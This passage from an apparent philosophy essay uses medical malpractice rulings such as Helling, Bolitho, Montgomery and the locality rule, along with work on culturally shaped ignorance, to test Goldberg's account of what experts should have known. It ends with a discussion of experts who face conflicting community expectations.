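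Peizer also objected that many other tests are simple, cheap and safe, so doctors might feel they had to perform all of them. Other courts had declined to hold doctors liable over far larger risks, including a drug reaction with a probability of up to 1%. In 1975 the Washington legislature passed a statute meant to nullify *Helling*. It required patients to prove that a doctor had not exercised the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". But a profession can possess learning that its members do not use, so this wording did not fully rule out the reasoning in *Helling*. In 1979 the court that had decided *Helling* held in *Gates v. Jensen*, another glaucoma case, that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual care.

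*Helling* is the boldest of the American decisions, but a poor example of a profession that fell short. The ophthalmologists had a reason for their age limit on routine glaucoma testing, and the judges who rejected it seem to have misunderstood the test.

### Responsible opinion in British courts

English judges protected doctors even when they didn't follow the majority. John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression in 1954. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, nobody held him down, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. American courts have a similar rule when medicine has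 two schools of thought.

For decades judges seldom asked what made a body of opinion responsible. The House of Lords took up the question in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and a doctor did not come when nurses called her. He suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that expert support protects a doctor only if the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, a judge may find that their opinion cannot withstand logical analysis. He did not think this was such a case, and the family lost.

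One of the precedents he relied on, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), concerned solicitors in Hong Kong who had paid over a client's money in return for another solicitor's promise to deliver the property documents. Nearly all solicitors there did the same. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, found the client's solicitors negligent because the risk was foreseeable and easy to avoid. This case is more convincing than *Helling* because the judges understood the risk as well as the profession did.

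Under *Bolitho*, as under Goldberg's legitimacy conditions, some of the standards professionals actually apply are rejected. Rejecting a standard leaves a gap in Goldberg's account, but a court does not face that gap, because the general duty to take reasonable care still applies and the judge can ask what a careful professional would have done instead.

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal about what doctors must tell their patients. Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, and there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with cerebral palsy. Other doctors supported the obstetrician's silence, but the court held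 that it was not for doctors to decide whether patients should be told of such risks. Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Of these rulings, *Montgomery* comes closest to the proposal that the reasonable expectations of dependants should set the standard.

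*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), also from Scotland, gave the profession back some control. Neil McCulloch died of a cardiac arrest at 39, after doctors had suspected inflammation around his heart. His cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and she did not think they were appropriate. His family argued that she should have told him about them. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the *Bolam* test, as qualified by *Bolitho*, determines which alternative treatments count as reasonable. If a doctor judges four out of ten possible treatments reasonable, and responsible medical opinion supports her, she must tell the patient about all four but need not mention the other six.

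Under *McCulloch*, a patient is entitled to hear about every option his doctor properly thinks reasonable, including ones she does not recommend. But he may never hear about a good treatment that responsible doctors wrongly dismiss. Had *McCulloch* applied in 1990, it would have helped a British ulcer patient only if his doctor already considered antibiotics a reasonable option or if her reasons for dismissing them were unsound.

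### The American restatement

Members of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024, according to the institute's announcement, *Torts* (2024). Restatements are influential summaries of the law, but they aren't binding until courts or legislatures adopt them. Section 5 requires "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. The restatement treats customary practice as evidence, but not as decisive.

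Peters, who advised the drafters, thinks this is less radical than it sounds. By 2000, about 40% of states already judged doctors by what a reasonable doctor would have done. In many of the others, judges let experts testify about whether care was acceptable, without asking whether it was usual. Even so, the drafters argued over how much weight to give custom. An early version included a presumption that customary care met the standard, and to Peters's surprise the strongest opposition came from lawyers who represent patients. The drafters removed the presumption but kept a comment that prevailing practices are "usually" competent. They also avoided the phrase "reasonable physician", Peters believes, because they worried that jurors would invent their own medical standards. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a supplement to a health law casebook, still describes section 5 as adopting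 a "reasonable physician" standard.

In Goldberg's terms, section 5 of the restatement replaces a predictive expectation (what doctors could be predicted to do) with a normative one (what they hold each other to). This helps when doctors are lax. Peters cites evidence that fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Doctors who accept such a recommendation and ignore it fall below their own idea of competence, and under section 5 it is no defence that many others do the same. A doctor in 1995 who never looked for bacteria in ulcer patients would have had trouble meeting this standard.

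Section 5 does much less to address capture. In 2000 many doctors sincerely believed that prescribing OxyContin for back pain was competent practice, so peer opinion would have protected those who did it. The doctors in *Helling* would probably have won too, since no expert at their trial said that a competent ophthalmologist would have tested a patient of Helling's age who had no suspicious symptoms.

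Guidelines and research may limit this protection. Kaye and Appelbaum (2025), in *Medical Malpractice Coming Changes and Their Impact on Psychiatry*, expect the restatement's new standard to encourage judges and juries to consider both. But they add that the court must still decide whether other professionals would consider the care competent in light of the evidence. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, read the restatement as letting juries override outdated customs in some cases. They note that it doesn't settle how to treat guidelines of uneven quality, which is a serious gap when an industry has influenced the people who write them. Both articles expect adoption to happen state by state.

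The US Supreme Court has already considered the restatement in a free-speech case, *Chiles v. Salazar*. On 31 March 2026, the court sided with a counsellor who was challenging Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors (attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity) as it applied to talk therapy. According to the ALI Adviser, the institute's blog, the majority cited the restatement to show that malpractice law sometimes lets patients agree to unusual care, which Colorado's law did not, while Justice Jackson's dissent quoted section 5 as the standard that states have traditionally enforced. In a passage that Science-Based Medicine quotes critically, the majority wrote that a prevailing standard "cannot mark the outer boundary of what they may say tomorrow". Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision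 greatly weakens professions' authority over what their members tell clients. The majority shared Hand's assumption that a whole profession can be wrong, but concluded from it that members may say things their profession rejects, whereas Hand had concluded that they may have to do more than it asks.

### Should judges defer to custom?

The main argument for deference is that judges and jurors do not know enough medicine to improve on what doctors do. Peizer calls customary practice a collective medical judgement, built up through experience, and thinks a court that sets it aside is more likely to rely on incomplete or oversimplified information. The judges' mistakes about the pressure test in *Helling* support this argument. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because the court saw one woman who had lost most of her sight but not the thousands of young patients for whom the test would have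 found nothing.

Deference also gives doctors fair warning of what the law requires. Without it, Peizer argues, they cannot know whether their usual procedures are safe from challenge, and they may practise defensive medicine, ordering tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some judges and scholars have also said that doctors deserve more trust than tug owners because they set their standards with patients rather than profits in mind.

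Peters answers that this trust is out of date. He cites studies in which cardiologists who performed invasive procedures recommended them far more often than other cardiologists did, and doctors who owned a laboratory ordered more laboratory work. Customs can also persist without evidence, or long after the evidence has turned against them. For decades, cancer doctors were so sure of radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and surrounding muscle, that they prevented trials of it. Deference also produces defensive medicine, and university doctors have often told Peters that it was legally safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited treatments than to abandon them.

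Juries also seem less hostile to doctors than the argument from hindsight implies. In studies that Peters reviews, patients won only half of the jury trials that independent medical experts thought they should have won. When the experts thought a patient's case was weak, juries disagreed with them 10–20% of the time, whereas medical reviewers disagree with each other 25–30% of the time. Many courts in these trials still told jurors to respect custom, so the figures are only a rough guide to what jurors would do with more freedom. The figures also don't cover decisions by judges, and in Helling's case the judges overruled a jury that had sided with her doctors.

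The case for deference is strongest when a question needs specialist judgement and nobody in the profession has objected to the usual answer. It is weak when a precaution is easy to take and outsiders can see its value, as with the radios and the Hong Kong solicitors, or when published research has contradicted an industry for decades, as with asbestos. The opioid prescriptions of 2000 fall between these cases. Anyone who read the 1980 letter could see its weakness, but judging how cautiously to treat a patient in severe pain took medical expertise.

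### From legal liability to what someone should have known

A defender of Goldberg could cite these decisions in support. Law is a social practice too, and anyone who runs a tug or treats patients takes part in it. If that practice requires reasonable care, the barge owners were entitled to expect it, whatever was usual among tugs. This explains how a court can hold a whole trade liable, and it gives Goldberg a wider practice to appeal to when a profession is lax. But a requirement of reasonable care does not specify radios. Hand concluded that it required them by considering what they cost and what they protected against, not whether anyone expected tugs to have them. His reasoning therefore fits better with the view that the work itself determines what people doing it should know.

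Courts' reasons for deferring to professional custom mostly do not apply to the philosophical question of what a professional should have known. A jury's ignorance of medicine is a good reason for the jury not to overrule doctors, but it is not evidence that the doctors are right. A court that finds for a doctor who followed custom may simply have been unable to tell whether the custom was good enough. Someone asking what the doctor should have known does not have to decide by the end of a trial, and can wait for better evidence or consult people who have it.

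Losing a case does not show that a professional's belief was unjustified. Helling's doctors believed that her contact lenses were causing her trouble. Glaucoma is rare at her age, so this belief was reasonable until her symptoms suggested otherwise. The court faulted them for not doing a test. On Goldberg's view, if she was entitled to expect the test, the result they never obtained may have defeated the justification for their belief. One can accept that the doctors should pay damages and still doubt that a result they never had could do this.

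Justice Utter, who agreed with the result in *Helling*, was uneasy about the word "negligent" because it seemed to blame doctors who had taken all their profession's usual precautions. He thought the court was really choosing who should bear a loss, the innocent patient or the doctors who could have prevented it with a simple test. He preferred to call this something close to strict liability and noted that a defendant with insurance can often bear the loss more easily. Utter's argument does not carry over to Goldberg's Epistemic Strict Liability, because calling a belief unjustified does not shift a loss from one person to another. Goldberg therefore needs a different reason for holding people to evidence they never had.

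Courts also consider an expert's ignorance only when it injures someone, so nobody could sue the leading expert on an extinct language for ignoring thirty years of inscriptions.

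## Can what an expert should know differ from one place or culture to another?

If what an expert should have known depends on what those around her expect, an ulcer doctor whose town is content with the stress theory escapes a criticism that would apply to an equally ignorant doctor in a town that expects more. Still, what an expert should know does sometimes depend on where she is. A village doctor without a scanner need not read scans as well as a doctor at a city hospital, and Simion is right that we can expect people in Eastern Europe, but not people in Canada, to know a lot about Eastern European history. So a critic of Goldberg needs a way to tell acceptable local variation from variation that merely excuses ignorance.

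### A test for local differences

A difference in what experts in two places should know is acceptable if they would still have reason to know those different things after people in the two places swapped expectations and nothing else changed. Otherwise, the difference rested only on what people expected.

Suppose the villagers start to expect their doctor to read brain scans, and patients in the city stop expecting it. The village still has no scanner, so the skill would be of little use, and city patients still need a doctor who has it. The difference in what the two doctors should know therefore passes the test. So does Simion's, since Romanians would still have studied Romanian history at school and Canadians would not. But her example concerns ordinary people. A historian of Eastern Europe who teaches in Toronto should know as much about the region as one who teaches in Bucharest, because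 they do the same work.

Because the village doctor has no scanner, she doesn't need to know how to read scans, but she must still recognise a head injury that needs one and know where to send the patient. The test therefore needs a second part, which requires experts who lack some knowledge for good local reasons to know enough to see when a case is beyond them.

The ulcer doctor has no good reason to know less than a doctor in the next town. If the two towns exchanged expectations, patients in both would still have the same disease, the same journals would still arrive by post, and antibiotics would still be cheap. Even if nobody in her town could examine the inside of a stomach, she could refer patients to someone who can.

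The test only picks out the cases where nothing differs except an expectation. A defender of Goldberg may object that the test is based on the assumption that expectations cannot matter in themselves, but Goldberg can still say that the difference is legitimate in those cases, although that is hard to believe in the ulcer doctor's case.

### The village surgeon and the city anaesthetist

American courts dealt with the same problem through the locality rule, judging a doctor by the standards of doctors in the same or similar areas. LSU Law Center's *The Locality Rule* attributes the rule to "parochialism and necessity".

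The best-known early case is *Small v. Howard* (1880), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. Glass had cut Small's wrist to the bone, severing the arteries and tendons, and he sued Dr Howard, a general practitioner in a country town of 2,500 people, for treating it badly. The court ruled against Small, holding that Howard needed only the skill of ordinary doctors "in similar localities", not that of eminent surgeons in large cities. It reasoned that a village doctor rarely performed difficult operations and had few chances to watch others perform them.

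The ruling excused less than its reputation suggests. The judges supposed that a village doctor might be well informed about the *theory* of every part of medicine, and they excused only his lack of practice. The trial judge had also told the jury to take account of the advanced state of surgery, and had said that a doctor who was not qualified to treat a case should refer it to someone more skilful. *The Locality Rule Lives! Why?* (Ginsberg 2013) reports that an eminent surgeon was allegedly within four miles. The reasoning in *Small* would not help the ulcer doctor, because she could learn about the bacteria by reading.

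Both the idea and the main objection to it were older than *Small*. Ginsberg describes a Maine malpractice dispute of the 1820s in which a judge told jurors not to expect a surgeon in an obscure village to have the skill of one in London. In 1872, a dissenting judge in Iowa asked whether the law could really allow a doctor to be five years, or even a month, behind the progress of his profession.

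Massachusetts gave up the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). Theresa Brune had a baby in New Bedford in 1958, and a specialist gave her a spinal anaesthetic containing eight milligrams of pontocaine. Eleven hours later she fell when she tried to get out of bed, and her left leg remained numb and weak. Some doctors testified that good practice required five milligrams or less, but eight was customary in New Bedford. The trial judge told the jury that if New Bedford's doctors were "fifty percent inferior" to Boston's, the anaesthetist had only to be as good as other doctors in New Bedford. The jury found for the anaesthetist.

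The Supreme Judicial Court called this a *reductio ad absurdum* of the locality rule and overturned the verdict. New Bedford was a city of 100,000 people about fifty miles from Boston, and the defendant was a specialist, not a country doctor attempting difficult surgery. From then on, Massachusetts would compare general practitioners with the average qualified practitioner and specialists with the average member of their specialty, "taking into account the advances in the profession". Juries could still consider the medical resources available to a doctor, which is the part of the locality rule that passes the exchange test.

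The anaesthetist said the local dose was higher because New Bedford's obstetricians pressed on the uterus during delivery, which required stronger anaesthesia than the techniques used in Boston and New York. If pressing on the uterus was a sound way to deliver babies, the higher dose might have been a sensible adjustment. If it was only a local habit, he was using one custom to justify another, and the test has to cover the obstetricians too.

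Between *Small* and *Brune*, it became much easier for doctors outside large cities to keep up with medicine. Brune's lawyers pointed to changes in transport, communication and medical education. A Minnesota court quoted in *Brune* mentioned frequent medical society meetings, journal articles and hospital experience. Ginsberg adds licensing, board certification (national bodies examining specialists), continuing education and national practice guidelines. When a doctor in a small town can get the same training and information as one in Boston, distance no longer explains why she knows less.

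The rule also has the defect that worries Goldberg's critics. In 1967, the Supreme Court of Washington warned in *Pederson v. Dumouchel* that a small group of careless doctors could set a local standard lower than the law requires. Ginsberg thinks modern training makes this unlikely. Shared training makes doctors more alike, but it doesn't ensure that they are right. Family doctors across the United States were slow to look for bacteria in ulcer patients, and misleading claims about opioids spread through national journals and courses.

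A national standard therefore solves the problem of a town whose doctors lag behind the profession, but not of a whole profession that lags behind the evidence. Nikolic (2026) notes in *Regarded as Competent* that the commentary on the new American restatement of malpractice law bases the standard on what similar professionals "nationally" believe to be competent, but gives little guidance for cases where that belief conflicts with the evidence. Nikolic proposes that professional acceptance should stop protecting a practice once the evidence shows that it exposes patients to foreseeable harm which a competent, informed provider would avoid. Under that proposal, a whole country's doctors could not defend such a practice by pointing to their own custom, just as New Bedford's doctors could not rely on theirs.

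### Where the locality rule survives

Lawyers first tried the locality defence in England in 1807, but according to *The great Galway x rays case 1904* it never became well established in English or Irish law. Law Journal Newsletters (2007) counted 21 US states that still had some version of the rule. In 2013 Ginsberg found strict or nearly strict versions in Idaho, Arizona, Virginia, New York, Tennessee and Washington, although Washington's court had almost abandoned the rule in *Pederson*. MDedge's *Law & Medicine* describes a compromise in Louisiana, where specialists must meet a national standard but general practitioners need only meet their community's. Ginsberg (2025), in *The Ultra (And Nearly Ultra) Locality Rules Persist!*, discusses Idaho, Nebraska, Tennessee and Arkansas, and again calls for a national standard.

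Idaho has the strictest rule. A doctor's "community" is the area that the nearest general hospital ordinarily serves, and a patient's expert witness must have actual knowledge of the standard there. In *Suhadolnik v. Pressman* (2011), a patient became legally blind in one eye after cataract surgery in Boise. He claimed his surgeon had not asked properly about a drug that made the operation riskier. His expert was an experienced eye surgeon from Beverly Hills who had learned about Boise's standard by reading the defendant's own testimony. The Idaho Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, and the patient lost without a trial.

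Such disputes continue. In Nork and Heath, which reached the Idaho Supreme Court in 2025 and 2026, trial judges had ruled against patients because their experts did not show that they knew the local standard. In another 2026 case, the court held that a family's expert did have an adequate basis for his opinion. An outside expert can qualify by asking a local specialist about the local standard, or by showing that a state or national standard has replaced it. But a patient who needs a local doctor's help may struggle to find one willing to give evidence against a colleague.

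*Moving Towards a Workable Definition of 'Community' After Bybee v. Gorman* (Smith, 2016) lists three reasons why Idaho's legislature passed the rule in 1976: the gap between urban and rural medical facilities and education, the cost of malpractice insurance, and the difficulty of attracting good doctors. Only the first could justify a difference in what doctors should know. The other two are reasons for limiting lawsuits. A village may be better off with a poorly informed doctor than with none, but that doesn't mean its doctor knows enough.

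The rule can also reward ignorance. MDedge describes an older New York case in which a newborn went blind after prolonged oxygen treatment. The paediatrician relied on local custom, but the court held that he knew of the danger and should have used his own judgement. The ruling seems right, but if the same custom would have protected a colleague who had never read about the danger, doctors would be legally safer if they didn't read. MDedge reports a proposal, popular among writers on the subject, to judge doctors by the resources available locally while keeping their duty to refer patients elsewhere. This is close to the exchange test, and it would not protect the colleague.

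### When a whole culture does not know

A doctor whose town has fallen behind can learn from the next town, but ignorance shared by a whole culture may be harder to escape. For example, a doctor on an American plantation in 1850 might operate on enslaved patients without ether because he believes they feel little pain. His teachers, his colleagues and the planters who pay him believe the same. Local expectations are his only possible excuse, since his patients feel pain as other people do and he has ether, which he keeps for white patients. Philosophers disagree about whether people in his position are to blame.

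Michele Moody-Adams doubts that a culture can make its members unable to see that something is wrong. In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), she argues that many apparent examples are cases of affected ignorance, in which people choose not to know what they could and should know. Goldberg reports in a note to *Should have known* that Moody-Adams thinks American slaveholders did not defend slavery in good faith. The plantation doctor hears his patients scream. If he avoids asking what the screams mean because the answer would be inconvenient, his culture did not cause his ignorance, though it gave him an excuse for it.

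Gideon Rosen is more willing to excuse. *Culpability and Ignorance* (2002) describes a slaveholder in the ancient Hittite empire, where almost nobody questions slavery. Rosen argues that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. The Hittite may have thought about right and wrong as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask of him and still never have doubted that he was entitled to own people. If so, he did something terrible but was not to blame for it.

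Both positions depend on whether a person had a real opportunity to know better, so they are closer than they look. By 1850 abolitionists had been publishing for decades, and defenders of slavery were writing replies. Moody-Adams's explanation is therefore more convincing for the plantation doctor, and Rosen's for the Hittite. They would still disagree about a doctor whose self-interest had shaped his beliefs without his noticing. Rosen would want to find an earlier failing for which the doctor was to blame, whereas Moody-Adams is more willing to hold him responsible for not examining a belief that suited him.

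Cheshire Calhoun adds a response that does not depend on blame. In *Responsibility and Reproach* (1989), she considers moral knowledge that only a small group has reached, such as feminists' criticisms of practices most people still find normal. People outside the group may not be to blame, but reproaching them can still be right, because otherwise they will carry on and nobody will learn. In *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons* (2024), she again argues that holding people accountable involves more than blaming them. People can be accountable for meeting norms they do not yet understand, as long as they can learn. So when a visiting colleague tells the ulcer doctor that she should have known about the bacteria, he may be treating her as someone who can still become a good doctor.

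That purpose is missing when the person is long dead. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance* (2010), Miranda Fricker responds to the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that moral judgements can lose their point when a society is too remote from ours. Fricker thinks it is inappropriate to blame people for failing to go beyond the ordinary moral thinking of their time, but that we can be disappointed that they did not take an exceptional step that was open to them.

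Being disappointed in someone is a weaker criticism than saying that he should have known. We might be disappointed in a doctor of 1985 who took no interest in the first reports linking bacteria to ulcers, without thinking that he should have known what caused ulcers. The plantation doctor's failure was worse, because it took no exceptional insight to recognise that a screaming patient was in pain.

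### Does excusing the expert answer the objection?

Goldberg notes that Calhoun's distinction between reproach and blame is very close to a moral version of his own distinction between "should have known" and culpable ignorance. He also thinks his account is compatible with Rosen's, because saying that people should have known something does not always mean blaming them. Goldberg could therefore accept an excuse for the plantation doctor and still say that the doctor should have known his patients were in pain.

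This explains why people hesitate to condemn those who grew up in a bad culture, and it doesn't imply that those people knew enough. But on Goldberg's account, the ulcer doctor needs an excuse only if someone was entitled to expect her to know about the bacteria, and nobody in her town expects it. Separating blame from "should have known" therefore leaves the parochialism objection unanswered. Goldberg no longer has to say whether the doctor is to blame, but he still has to say who was entitled to expect more of her.

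Goldberg is in a better position here than in the case of the lax community, where nobody expected doctors to know about the bacteria, so there was no better expectation for his legitimacy conditions to select. Here, doctors outside the ulcer doctor's town do expect doctors to know about them, and Goldberg's first condition refers only to "someone else", who could live anywhere.

### Responsible people in flawed practices

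Another possibility is that being responsible already involves questioning local norms, as Holroyd and Jones (2026) argue in *Responsibly Navigating Social Practices*. They criticise Calhoun's idea of compliance responsibility, on which responsible people know and generally follow the basic norms around them and trust others to do the same. Holroyd and Jones think this works for practices that function well, such as using a library. Where norms are flawed, they argue, responsible people need to be *norm-responsive*, which means judging how well a norm serves the people it affects and then deciding whether to follow, negotiate or resist it.

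One of their examples comes from the philosopher Lori Watson, a woman whom strangers usually take for a man. In the women's toilets she risks being shouted at and confronted, and in the men's she is afraid that somebody will notice her. She understands the norms and would follow them if she could. Her difficulty shows that something is wrong with the norms, and a responsible person might reasonably try to change them.

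Holroyd and Jones suggest that we could trust each other by default to be norm-responsive, though they do not fully defend this. If they are right, the ulcer patient could expect his doctor to ask whether her town's standards are good enough, even if he does not know what better standards would require. Goldberg's second condition already allows for such expectations.

However, Watson can see the fault in the norm because she suffers from it. The ulcer doctor doesn't suffer from the stress theory, and its failures are easy to miss when ulcers heal temporarily on their own. Holroyd and Jones draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's point that people take part in several practices at once and can use what they learn in one to criticise another. The ulcer doctor belongs to medicine as well as to her town, so she can compare the town's habits with those of medicine more widely. A healer with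 no contact with other healers would have much less to compare his practice with, so it would be harder to say that he should have questioned what he was taught.

### The people outside

Local standards are least defensible when they put people elsewhere at risk. Suppose an engineer looks after a mining company's dam, and everyone in the mining town expects him only to keep the mine running. He has never learned how heavy rain weakens the dam, and one spring it collapses onto a village in the next valley. The villagers had no dealings with the company and took no part in any practice that gave them a right to expect anything of its engineers. If such rights came only from practices, the villagers could not complain that he should have known.

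Goldberg can appeal to his other source, the general moral expectations that people have of one another. Anyone who takes charge of something that could kill people should learn how to keep it safe, and the people it endangers are entitled to expect this whether or not they belong to that person's community. Similarly, the court in the asbestos case held that manufacturers owed a warning to workers who were not their customers.

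The plantation doctor treated his patients every week, so they were not outsiders in the same sense, but the people who ran the practice gave them no right to expect anything. If an expectation counted only when the practice recognised the person who held it, a community could lower its experts' obligations by excluding the people they harm. That would be intolerable, so the patients' expectation that he take their pain seriously must count even though nobody with power accepted it.

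Van Schoelandt (2018) argues in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect each other to recognise the demand being made. He thinks they usually cannot expect this when a moral demand is supposed to hold independently of any social practice. On that view, an outsider who suffers no harm, such as a specialist in a distant city, should probably not resent the ulcer doctor. But the specialist can still truthfully say that the doctor should have known, provided someone, such as the doctor's patient, was entitled to expect it. A historian can say the same about the plantation doctor.

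Van Schoelandt's view can still allow the villagers' resentment, even though they share no practice with the engineer. He judges what people should know by what they would recognise if they reasoned moderately better than they do. The engineer would not need to reason much better to see that people living below a dam want it to hold.

Outsiders can also expect too much. A medical association in a rich country might expect every doctor in the world to master a test that most patients in poor countries will never be able to afford. That expectation is as parochial as those in the ulcer doctor's town, even though the association is better informed. Outsiders' expectations, like local ones, are therefore justified only when experts' work gives them a reason to have the knowledge.

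This leaves Goldberg with a difficulty about the ulcer patient. Doctors elsewhere expect his doctor to know about the bacteria, but they don't depend on her, and the patient, who does, is content with the stress theory. Goldberg can say that the patient *would have* the expectation if he were better informed. This is easier to believe here than in the lax community, because he would only have to meet someone whose ulcer had been cured in the next town. But the cure would work equally well on him whether or not he came to expect his doctor to know about it.

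## What should an expert know when two communities expect different things?

Many experts answer to more than one community. An ulcer doctor may belong to two medical bodies, one committed to the bacterial explanation of ulcers and the other to the stress theory. She cannot satisfy both, however hard she studies. Some other conflicts are easier to escape.

Let *A* be the set of things one community expects an expert to know, and *B* the set of things the other expects. Their demands can differ in three ways:

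- One community asks for everything the other does and more, so *A* ⊂ *B*.
- The demands are compatible, but nobody has time to learn everything in *A* ∪ *B*.
- *A* contains some proposition *p*, and *B* contains its denial, ¬*p*.

An expert can satisfy both communities by meeting the stricter one's expectations only when those include everything the other community expects. In the mid-1990s, American stomach specialists seem to have expected more of each other about ulcers than family doctors did, so a doctor who belonged to both groups could have satisfied both by learning what the specialists expected. An engineer who designs artificial heart valves can't do the same, because cardiologists will expect her to know about the heart however much she learns about how materials wear out. A doctor also can't satisfy a group that rejects the bacterial explanation of ulcers by learning more about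 bacteria.

A rule that requires experts to do more may not require them to know more. SCAN Health Plan's *Adult Preventive Health Care Schedule* (2024) reproduces a recommendation from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts on preventive medicine, that people at increased risk be screened for hepatitis B. If a second body recommended screening every adult, doctors would have to order more tests, but they could follow the rule without knowing who is at increased risk.

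Even when one community expects everything the other does and more, an expert who meets only the lower expectation may have done enough, because the higher one may be parochial.

### More guidelines than hours

Cardiologists and materials engineers may each expect no more of a heart valve designer than of their own members, but together they can expect more than one person can learn. Primary care doctors face a similar problem with the amount of work expected of them. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (2022) estimated that an American primary care doctor working alone would need 26.7 hours a day to follow the guidelines for an ordinary set of patients.

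The researchers created 1,000 imaginary practices, each with 2,500 patients, from the records of a national health survey. They worked out which preventive services each patient qualified for and which of ten common chronic diseases each had, and added up the time that care would take. Prevention needed 14.1 hours a day, chronic disease 7.2, acute problems 2.2, and paperwork and messages 3.2. They had little data on how long chronic disease visits last, so they assumed ten minutes for each disease. Assuming five minutes lowered the total by only 3.6 hours a day. At ten minutes, a doctor with 1,500 patients would still have needed 16 hours a day.

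*Family Physicians as Team Leaders* gives an older estimate of 21.7 hours and found that family doctors actually spent about 1.3 hours a day on prevention. Lin (2025), in *Is There Enough Time for Prevention in Primary Care?*, reports that the task force keeps recommending more services for larger groups of people.

These figures measure how long it takes to provide the care, which may be much longer than it takes to learn what the guidelines recommend. More than ten of the 26.7 hours go on counselling, especially about diet and obesity. A doctor can learn in a minute that studies have found obesity counselling effective when patients attend a dozen or more sessions a year, but providing those sessions takes many hours. So the estimate shows that many reasonable demands can add up to an impossible one, even if nobody asked for that much in total, but it does not show that the guidelines are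 too long to learn.

In the same study, sharing the work reduces the doctor's day to 9.3 hours, mostly because dietitians and counsellors take over the counselling. Knowledge can be shared too. If the valve designer works with a cardiologist, she needs only enough cardiology to know which questions to ask him. But this solves her problem only if both professions stop expecting her to know everything herself.

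### Does "should" imply "can"?

The demand made by Goldberg's imperious boss is illegitimate partly because no ordinary human could meet it. The valve designer's difficulty is different, because an ordinary human could meet either profession's demand, but not both, and neither profession demands both.

She might appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", which Goldberg refuses to apply to expectations. In a note to *Should have known*, he argues that the principle would rule out the cases of ignorance without warning that interest him most, and he thinks some of those cases are clear. He compares this reply to the philosopher Richard Feldman's appeal to "role oughts", things people ought to do because of their roles. For example, a teacher ought to explain things clearly even if he is unable to. Goldberg regards role oughts as a special case of what others are entitled to expect.

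The hopeless teacher falls short of a standard that other teachers meet. But if nobody could learn everything that both professions expect of the valve designer, there is no competent valve designer to compare her with. So Goldberg could keep his refusal and add a weaker principle, that people are required to know only what competent people with the same combination of roles could know. This would excuse the valve designer, but not someone who fell short through bad luck or lack of talent.

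The weaker principle doesn't settle which demand should give way. Goldberg says people who value truthfulness may give up their expectation of it when a strong enough competing value creates a conflicting expectation. This makes sense where people hold both values and can weigh them. But cardiologists and engineers may each think the other profession should ask for less.

Goldberg discusses conflicting and underspecified standards in the last chapter of *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, which is about epistemic responsibility in its social context. He also argues there that legitimate practices must be fair and moral. That requirement can settle a conflict between a decent community and an unjust one, but cardiology and engineering may both meet it, and then it can't settle a conflict between them. Habgood-Coote refers readers to this discussion in his review of the book, but he still has doubts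 about applying Goldberg's account to real practices.

Vague standards make it too easy to excuse an expert's ignorance. Suppose cardiologists expect the valve designer only to "keep up with the field". Under Goldberg's second condition, she should know about a particular trial only if she could not meet that expectation without knowing about it. She could probably keep up with the field without ever coming across that trial. If so, the condition fails, even for a lazy colleague who could have read about the trial in an afternoon.

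Without the weaker principle, Goldberg has to accept that some experts will fall short whatever they do. This is less harsh than it sounds, since he does not blame everyone who should have known something. Some of these experts also caused the problem themselves, like people who promise to be in two places at once. It is harder to accept that an overloaded expert's beliefs lose their justification because she could not read everything. Côté-Bouchard (2019), in *"Ought" implies "can" against epistemic deontologism*, argues that "ought implies can" counts against treating claims about justification as claims about what people ought to believe. If Côté-Bouchard is right, Goldberg may still say that she should have known more, but he needs another reason for calling her beliefs unjustified.

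### The double agent

When two communities expect an expert to hold contradictory beliefs, more time does not help. Benton imagines Rose, a double agent for two spy agencies. Each agency is wrong about some things, perhaps because Rose has misled it, and expects her to have evidence she knows is false.

Suppose Rose has visited a missile factory and knows that it is inland. She has given one agency a forged report that places it on the coast, and that agency expects all its officers to take the report into account.

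Goldberg's theory of normative defeat sets a limit on how justified a belief can be. Let *E* be the evidence a person has, and *N* the further evidence she should have had. Her belief that *p* can be no more justified than it is on *E*, and no more justified than it would be if she acquired *N* as well and responded to it rationally. Benton expresses justification as probability, which gives

justification for *p* ≤ min{P(*p* | *E*), P(*p* | *E* & *N*)}.

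Suppose Rose's own evidence makes it 95% probable that the factory is inland, and the report would reduce this to 30% if she took it at face value. Her belief could then be no more than 30% justified, although she has seen the factory and wrote the report herself. The other agency's expectations would undermine more of her beliefs too. Benton adds that if liars should have had the false evidence they give others, they would apparently not know that their own lies were false.

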